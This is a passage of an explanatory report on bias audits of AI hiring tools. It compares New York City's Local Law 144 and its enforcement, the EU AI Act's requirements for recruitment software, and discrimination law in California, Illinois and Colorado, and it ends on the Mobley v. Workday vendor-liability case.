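Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, while the Cornell study found nine such ratios out of 386, or 2.3%. The first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. An audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they were distributed at random, about four in ten audits of that size would contain at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection of audits.

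With so many comparisons, some low ratios will arise by chance, especially in small groups, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. When the researchers treated each audit's results by sex, by race and by both as separate sets, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, the tool had favoured a group of White applicants over a non-White group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The others showed no clear pattern.

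Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The most selected group is the benchmark, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the benchmark.

Whether the auditor excludes a small group can move a result across the 0.8 line. Suppose a tool selects 12 of 20 Native Hawaiian applicants, 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants. Measured against the Native Hawaiian rate of 60%, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. If the auditor excludes the small group and uses the White rate of 50%, the ratio is 0.84. Auditors have a good statistical reason not to compare everyone else with a group of 20, but two competent auditors could publish different ratios from the same data.

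Some auditors and vendors drew confident conclusions anyway. One audit used only test data and showed every result in green, for "clear". Another auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The city sets no pass mark, so these verdicts rest on the auditors' own criteria.

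### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and the published ratios exclude them. Several audits had far more applicants with missing data than without. Employers can do little about this, because applicants don't have to disclose their race or sex and auditors aren't allowed to guess.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. The extreme cases are that all *x* belong to this group and the tool rejected every one of them, or that all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate must lie between these:

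s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the limits for the impact ratio.

For example, a group might have 200 known applicants, 90 of whom were selected, for a selection rate of 0.45. If the best group's rate is 0.50, the audit reports a ratio of 0.90, which is above four-fifths. But another 100 applicants are of unknown group. If they all belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate is 90 ÷ 300, or 0.30, and the ratio is 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the rate is 190 ÷ 300, or about 0.63, and the ratio is 1.27, meaning this group's rate is higher than that of the group reported as best. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, so the reported 0.90 does not establish that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

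Of the ratios that the researchers could check in this way, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8. That figure probably overstates the problem. The same unknown applicants cannot belong to every group at once, so the lower limits in a single audit cannot all be true. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%. This assumption might be too generous, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

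An auditor could narrow the range without learning anyone's race. The tool also scored or sorted the applicants whose race is unknown, so the auditor can usually find out how many of them it selected. Suppose it selected 45 of the 100. The group's selection rate would be lowest if the unknown applicants who belong to it were exactly the 55 who were rejected, and highest if they were exactly the 45 who were selected.

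| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 40 belong to this group, in line with its share of known applicants | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| The tool selected 45 of them, but their groups are unknown | 0.71 | 1.10 |

If the best group has 300 known applicants, as in the second row, this group makes up 40% of the total. Every row keeps the best group's rate at 0.50, as Gerchick and colleagues do. In practice that rate could change too, which would widen the range. For instance, if the 45 successful unknown applicants all belonged to the best group and the other 55 to this one, the ratio would fall to 0.62. The rule requires employers to publish only the total number of unknown applicants. Publishing how many of them the tool selected would take almost no effort and would still rule out the most extreme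 cases.

### The Comptroller's audit of the department

In December 2025, the Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that it had not received a significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

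One reason was that complaints got lost. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's hotline, posing as people with complaints about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper, the hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

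Applicants seldom know enough to complain, so better call handling would not have solved the problem. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) similarly warns employers that structured reviews often find violations that individual complaints would not.

The department carried out one such review. It looked at the audits posted by 32 companies named in publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

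No court has tested the 17 potential violations, and one company could account for several. But the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations, so it is not surprising that it missed some. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could show how many employers had unlawfully published none.

*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department's review of the 32 companies shows that it could at least read public websites without waiting for a complaint.

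### The department's reply

The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

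But the department would not commit to researching why complaints were so rare, creating a process for finding violations without them, or investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals weaken its claim about non-compliance. A department that receives few complaints, partly because the hotline loses some, will see little evidence of violations unless it looks for them.

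The department's point about resources is stronger. Mayuga told the council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 13 investigators in the labour standards office at the end of 2025. The department recorded 2,494 worker-protection complaints that year, so few of those investigators are likely to have had time to check whether an auditor used random numbers.

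### Enforcement under Commissioner Levine

Samuel Levine took over the department in January 2026, after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His early priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions rather than bias audits, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

By the autumn, Levine was paying more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported on a speech in which he set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, which include Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale wrote that the department had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advised companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools. The department may now be better able to check audits,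 though a law firm that defends companies has an interest in making the risk sound serious.

No fine under Local Law 144 seems to be on the public record. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI carries out audits under the law, describe enforcement actions as "rare", so there may have been warnings or settlements that DCWP did not publicise. Penalties elsewhere in the hiring business can be large. According to DCWP's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers*, CMP Employment Agency must pay $2,266,500 in civil penalties and more than $979,600 to the people it harmed, in a case about illegal fees, not hiring software.

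The law's requirements appear unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's official page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed the 2021 law and its rule but no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees.

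## The EU AI Act: bias testing as a condition of sale and use

New York City lets companies sell and use a hiring tool whatever its audit finds. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats hiring software more like a lift or a medical device, whose maker must show that it is safe before selling it. The Act covers the search for bias in its rules on risk management, data and documentation, though it does not call this a "bias audit". The provider, not the employer, must do most of the work.

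The Act's rules for hiring software do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, a company that brings out new CV-screening software will have to take a series of steps before selling it.

### Which software is high-risk

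Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Recruitment is one of them, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. New York's law doesn't cover software that decides whom to invite to apply.

Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that scores them almost certainly does not. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the marked-up text of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work. A CV score fits that definition however much or little recruiters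 rely on it. New York employers can argue that a score was only one factor among several, but that argument would not help a provider in the EU.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before sale, show them to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Outsiders will therefore be able to look up which companies claim to be exempt, which they cannot do in New York.

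Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would seem to meet the last condition and would then have all of a provider's obligations. The chatbot's maker must help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

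### The provider sets its own thresholds

Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks its software poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and must judge any remaining risk to be acceptable.

The provider must also test the software before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the software's purpose. The Act leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to the provider, whereas New York prescribes the impact ratio but sets no pass mark. Because the provider must choose in advance, it can't run the test first and then pick whichever metric makes the result look best, but it can choose an easy threshold from the start.

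Small differences in how a threshold is worded can decide whether software passes. Suppose a provider tests its software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the software selects 300 of the men and 264 of the women, an impact ratio of 0.88. The software passes if the provider's threshold was a measured ratio of at least 0.8, but fails if the threshold was 95% confidence that the true ratio is at least 0.8, because the lower limit at that confidence level is about 0.78. With the same selection rates, the provider would need to test about 1,530 people of each sex to pass the stricter threshold.

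EU discrimination law doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Its counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" without objective justification. The four-fifths rule has no official standing in the EU, although a provider may adopt it as its own threshold.

### Examining the data for bias

The main provision on bias is Article 10, whose current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 10*. The provider must examine the software's training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. In employment, EU law prohibits discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and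 sexual orientation. This examination must therefore cover more than a New York audit, which can leave out age and disability.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must reflect the setting in which customers will use the software. A provider that trained its software on American CVs would struggle to show that the software suits employers in Poland, where degrees, job titles and career breaks differ.

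Article 10 covers data, not the outputs that a bias audit tests, and good data do not guarantee fair outputs. Suppose a provider trains its software on the records of 500 men and 500 women who were equally able. Managers had rated 200 of the men and 150 of the women as good candidates. Software that learns to copy the managers will select women at 0.75 times the rate of men, even though the data include equal numbers of each. The provider could find this problem only by comparing the managers' ratings with better evidence of ability. Article 10 encourages that comparison by requiring the provider to record its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

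The Act covers a system's outputs through the tests before sale and the instructions that come with the software. Under Article 13, the instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific groups. A reluctant provider could cite that phrase to justify leaving out the group results, though they seem appropriate for any software that screens job applicants.

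### Feedback loops

If software continues to learn after sale, Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* uses a hiring assistant as an example. If the software puts forward fewer women, employers hire fewer women, and the next version learns from a workforce with fewer successful women.

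A test before sale can miss this. Suppose the software starts with an impact ratio of 0.9 for women, and each round of learning lowers women's relative chances by a tenth. The ratio falls to 0.81 after one round and 0.73 after two, so a product that was fair enough when the provider tested it is unfair when customers are using it a year later.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15, which earlier research had largely neglected. The article's duty on feedback loops covers only software that "continue[s] to learn" after sale. A provider that collects customers' hiring decisions and trains a new version on them once a year might say that its software doesn't do this. The provider would still have to deal with feedback loops under Article 10, which requires providers to look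 especially hard for bias where outputs influence future inputs.

### Assessment, marking and registration

Before sale, the provider must draw up technical documentation that shows how the software meets the requirements. It must keep the documents for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The provider must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting.

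The next step is the conformity assessment, which the provider of CV-screening software does itself through a procedure the Act calls internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the instructions. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the software meets the requirements, and verifies that the way it designed the software matches the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to test the software or read the documentation.

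If the provider is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the software in the EU database. The registration includes the instructions for use, so any figures they contain on how the software performs for different groups will be public. These may be the closest EU equivalent to New York's published summaries. But the provider doesn't have to publish its technical documentation, where a reader would expect to find the test data, the thresholds and any results that fell short of them.

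A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the software continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider can therefore approve in advance some changes that could make its software less fair.

### When an outside body has to look

A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains. These include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions.

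| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| CV-screening software and other Annex III systems outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system whose provider has not, or for which no standards exist | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

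Notified bodies face much stricter rules than New York's auditors. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and neither they nor their senior managers may help to design, market or use high-risk systems. The Act also bars them from consultancy that could compromise their judgement, whereas New York's rule doesn't specifically address auditors' other services. National authorities approve notified bodies, monitor them and can withdraw their status, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. The EU therefore specifies more fully than New York who checks the auditor, but companies that sell hiring software never have to use a notified body.

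### After the sale

The provider must monitor how its software performs in use, following a plan included in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for these plans. If the provider has reason to think the software no longer complies, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the software, and must tell its customers. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. If the software unlawfully rejected older applicants across many employers, that would seem to qualify.

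National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that take unsafe products off the market, enforce these rules and can demand the documentation and logs. EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It also notes that people can complain to an authority and can obtain explanations of individual decisions that rely on Annex III systems. An applicant who suspects bias therefore has recourse, but an explanation of one rejection does not show how the software treats groups.

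Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law in each member state, may need the provider's file for their own cases. The 2026 amendment requires them to request it from the market surveillance authority, which must supply the documents without undue delay and get them from the provider or employer if necessary. Equality bodies keep any power they already have under other laws to ask companies directly. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, Article 77 allows an equality body to ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. This test is the closest the Act comes to a bias audit by someone the provider has neither chosen nor paid, but it happens only after the software is in use and someone suspects discrimination.

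The amendment gives some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models. The office alone will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms. For example, the office would supervise a developer that sold a recruitment tool based on its own language model, but a national authority would supervise a start-up that rented the same model to build a rival tool. The office may inspect premises, demand access to a system and appoint independent auditors to help it. If a national authority asks the office to look into a case, the office has four months to say whether it will.

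### What employers have to do

The employer's duties are lighter. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and must inform its own workers and their representatives before using one on them. If it has reason to think the software poses a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

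The Act doesn't expressly require an employer to measure selection rates. This is a serious gap, because the provider may have tested the software at a cut-off that few of its customers use. Employers must monitor the software on the basis of the provider's instructions, so a careful provider could fill the gap by telling customers there to check their own results, but other providers could leave this out.

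Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, this applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

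The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A private hospital that screens nurses' CVs with AI would therefore probably have to carry out an assessment, and a city council certainly would. Most private employers, such as supermarkets, law firms and car makers, would not. A bank has to assess software that scores borrowers, but apparently not software that screens its own job applicants.

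Even where the duty applies, the deployer must describe risks but need not measure them. The deployer may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. Under the 2026 amendment, the deployer may also refer to sections of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. This avoids duplicate work but also makes it easier to complete the form without thinking about a particular group of applicants.

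### The new dates, and software already on sale

The amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, delayed the start of the high-risk rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to AI in regulated products |
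| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Older software may stay exempt for much longer. The rules cover a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's recitals, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt that type and model. The provider can keep selling the model to new customers without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. In 2029 an employer could therefore lawfully buy CV-screening software whose training data the Act never required anyone to examine for bias.

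The effect of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update AI software often, and replacing the underlying model would surely qualify, so many products will probably lose their exemption within a few years. But the rule gives providers a reason to release products before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor. The exemption doesn't protect anyone from discrimination law, under which a rejected applicant can already sue.

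### Using sensitive data to find bias

Comparing how software treats different ethnic groups requires knowing or guessing each person's ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so providers can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

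The original Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems in Article 10(5). The amendment deleted that paragraph and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. Providers can rely on Article 4a now, more than a year before the high-risk rules apply, so that they can find and correct bias in time. Under the final text, the processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the provider must also meet six conditions:

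- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
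- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a also extends the exception to employers and other deployers of high-risk systems, and to companies that make or use any other AI system or model. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article permits them to test for bias but expressly does not require it.

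The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had concerns about this extension. Their joint opinion of 20 January 2026 on the Commission's proposal recommended that the use of such data continue to be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament then proposed stricter conditions in line with the opinion, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported. The final text requires strict necessity from everyone and applies all six conditions to those newly covered, so the two bodies got most of the safeguards they asked for. They had less success in limiting who may use the exception, which now covers providers and deployers of every kind of AI system.

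These conditions make it harder to test hiring software. An employer may know its applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, but the provider, who has to test the software before sale, usually does not. If the employer relied on Article 4a to collect those data, it could not pass them on. Pooling applicants' records from several employers, as New York allows, therefore looks impossible for ethnicity. Each employer could instead run the test itself and send the provider only the totals for each group, as long as the groups are large enough to conceal individuals.

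The ban on access by other parties could also keep out an independent auditor. Data protection lawyers might argue that a firm working under the provider's instructions is not an "other party", but an auditor that takes instructions from the company it audits is not very independent. If a provider corrects a bias in 2028 and deletes the data as required, an authority that checks in 2030 can read about the test but cannot repeat it. These rules protect applicants from misuse of their data, which is a real danger when the data record ethnicity and illness, but they make the provider's results harder to verify.

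A provider might avoid the problem by testing with invented CVs and changing only the names, which requires no sensitive data about real people. It has to consider such methods first, because Article 4a applies only if they would not be effective. But swapping names cannot reveal indirect discrimination, so a provider that wants to detect it has a good argument for needing data on real people.

### What providers can rely on without standards

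The Act is vague because the EU expected technical standards to fill in the details. European standards organisations write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard on bias could specify which measures to use, how many people to test and how to record the results.

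A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is responsible for these standards, which include one on managing bias and another on the quality of data sets. In June 2025, Davenport, the convenor of one of its working groups, was still presenting the text of Article 10 that the data standards have to cover (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, 2025). Thirteen months later, the EU cited the delay in the standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The law requires the Commission to have support in place in due time but doesn't move the dates again if the standards are late.

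Without them, a provider must work out its own method. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the provider must record in its quality management system how it will make sure that the software complies. It can draw on international standards, but these carry no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts them. Under Article 42, a provider that trains and tests the software on data reflecting the place and setting where customers will use it is presumed to have met the requirement to take account of that setting. The presumption doesn't cover the separate duty to look for bias.

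The Commission can also write its own "common specifications", which have the same effect as harmonised standards. It may do so if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. A provider that departs from these specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good.

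With no standards to follow, a company that sells a biometric system must have a notified body assess it, presumably because no company should assess its own product against criteria it wrote itself. Oddly, a company that sells CV-screening software may still assess its own product against its own criteria.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The best argument for self-assessment is that too few outsiders could assess these systems. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it said that existing product certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk, and it limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Annex III covers schools, banks, courts, police forces and welfare offices as well as recruiters. If each new system and each substantial modification had to wait for a handful of notified bodies, improvements, including corrections for bias, would be slow to reach users.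 The cost would also fall hardest on small companies.

Providers also know their software better than any outsider, and if they sign a false declaration, they face larger fines than New York's employers do. Hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee a proper test. New York requires independent auditors, but Gerchick and colleagues found one who had generated applicants' scores at random.

These limits of outside audits don't make self-assessment reliable. The provider chooses the data, the measure and the threshold, decides whether it has passed, and loses sales if it fails. In New York, readers discovered the random scores because employers had to publish their audits. A provider in the EU could make the same mistake in its technical documentation, and nobody would see it until an authority asked for the file.

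Self-assessment is also riskier for bias than for most other defects. Customers notice and complain when CV-screening software crashes or recommends people who can't do the job. But if it wrongly rejects disabled applicants, the employer never meets them, and the applicants don't know how anyone else fared. Market pressure, which helps maintain the quality of other self-assessed products, therefore does little to prevent bias. Finding it depends heavily on whether the authorities inspect files without waiting for complaints. New York's enforcement agency mostly waited, and it missed many of the possible violations that the state's auditors found.

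Article 43 allows the Commission, without a new law, to extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and the other uses in Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has protected people's rights and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge self-assessment, the Commission will need evidence from inspections and incident reports, and there won't be any for hiring software until well after December 2027.

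## US state discrimination laws: testing as evidence in court

California, Illinois and Colorado let employers use hiring software that nobody has audited. Their discrimination laws apply to the software's effects. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer's tests, or its failure to run any, can become evidence. Federal law works much the same way, although the federal government has been trying to narrow it since April 2025.

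### California: what a court may consider

California's regulations on "automated-decision systems" took effect on 1 October 2025. California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as a clarification of how existing law applies to AI. That law is the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main ban on employment discrimination. Council members stressed that the regulations create no new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025). The regulations cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. A California employer therefore cannot avoid them by saying that a score was only one factor among several, as a New York employer can under Local Law 144.

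Under the regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the defence against it. A court may consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. An employer does not break the regulations merely by not testing, so Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, of the employment law firm Littler, overstate the rule when they list anti-bias testing among the things the regulations "require". The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) is more accurate in advising that a bias audit "can help".

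Suppose three employers use the same tool, and its impact ratio for women is 0.72. The first tests it, finds that it penalises career breaks, removes that criterion and measures 0.91 the next time, which gives the employer useful evidence. The second relies on a three-year-old certificate from a vendor and has very little useful evidence. The third finds the 0.72 ratio and does nothing. It may be worse off than if it had never tested, because the claimant can show that it knew of the gap and did not act.

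An audit done to comply with New York's law may not help an employer much in a California discrimination case. It need not cover age or disability, both of which California law protects, so it would be poor evidence against a claim of age or disability discrimination. It may also compare how often each group scores above the median, when the employer interviews only the top few applicants.

An employer that avoids bias testing can still face statistical evidence in court. California employers must keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). A claimant's expert can use those records to calculate the ratios that a bias test would have produced.

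The regulations do not specify how much weight to give a good test or make it a complete defence. An employer whose tool has a disparate impact must still justify using it. California has separate new laws on who may audit AI systems, but they do not make testing mandatory under this rule.

### Illinois: a ban on effects

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL HB3773*, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes.

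The law does not prescribe a test, ratio or auditor. It also does not specify whether a good business reason excuses a gap, though Illinois courts usually look to federal case law on such questions. The state's human rights department must write rules to carry out the law, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

An employer that wants to know whether its tool complies has to design its own test. For the zip code ban, changing only the zip code on an application will show whether the tool uses it, but not why. The tool might favour applicants who live near the office, or it might have learned that past managers hired few people from mostly Black neighbourhoods. A better test compares a mostly Black and a mostly White neighbourhood with the same travelling time to the office, so that commuting cannot explain a difference in scores.

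### Colorado: a duty that never took effect

Colorado came closest to making companies look for bias. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to complete an annual impact assessment. The Act set no minimum impact ratio. A deployer that followed its rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

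The original Colorado AI Act never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, then repealed it before the second date, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Trackers that still list a February or June 2026 start are outdated.

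Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Companies must instead keep records and tell people about automated systems that materially influence important decisions about them. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Many industries are exempt, according to the privacy group EPIC. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

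Bias testing still matters in Colorado because a rejected applicant can sue under older discrimination laws. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that SB 26-189 makes developers and deployers liable under those laws according to their relative fault. Suppose a vendor sold a tool that had failed its own tests, and an employer ignored the instructions. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%, then on the simplest reading the vendor would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. SB 26-189 also voids contract terms that shield a company from liability for its own discrimination, so the vendor could not use its contract to make the employer pay both shares.

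| State | What the law provides on testing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Testing, or its absence, is relevant evidence | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | Nothing; the employer is liable for discriminatory effects | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | No required assessment; fault determines who pays | New law due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

### Why a company might keep its results secret

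A test result that shows a gap between groups helps a claimant with the first step of a disparate-impact case and shows that the employer knew about the gap. That knowledge alone would not prove disparate treatment, which requires intent. But it would look bad to a jury if the employer had a memo reporting a ratio of 0.6 and did nothing for two years.

Claimants can usually obtain such memos through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. This gives companies a reason to have their lawyers commission the test. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. If an auditor works for the lawyers and reports only to them, the company can argue that claimants have no right to the report.

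The protection covers the report but not the underlying facts, so a claimant can still ask for the applicants' scores and outcomes and repeat the calculation. A company also cannot normally rely on a favourable report in court while withholding the rest of the same investigation. This gives employers in California a difficult choice, because one that keeps its test confidential may look as if it never tested, and one that discloses it must disclose the unfavourable parts too.

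A confidential report cannot satisfy New York City's law, but an employer there could have its lawyers run a private test first and commission the official audit only if the figures look good.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: can the vendor be liable?

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He and four other applicants over 40 allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to a May 2025 order of the Northern District of California, the federal court hearing the case. Mobley, who is Black, also alleges discrimination based on race and disability.

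Federal employment law mainly binds employers, and Mobley does not allege that Workday was his employer (Law and the Workplace, 2025). He argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on that theory, which the EEOC supported. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she was partly trying to avoid a loophole. Without vendor liability, an employer could blame software it doesn't understand, and the vendor could reply that it never hired or rejected anyone. She did not find that Workday had discriminated.

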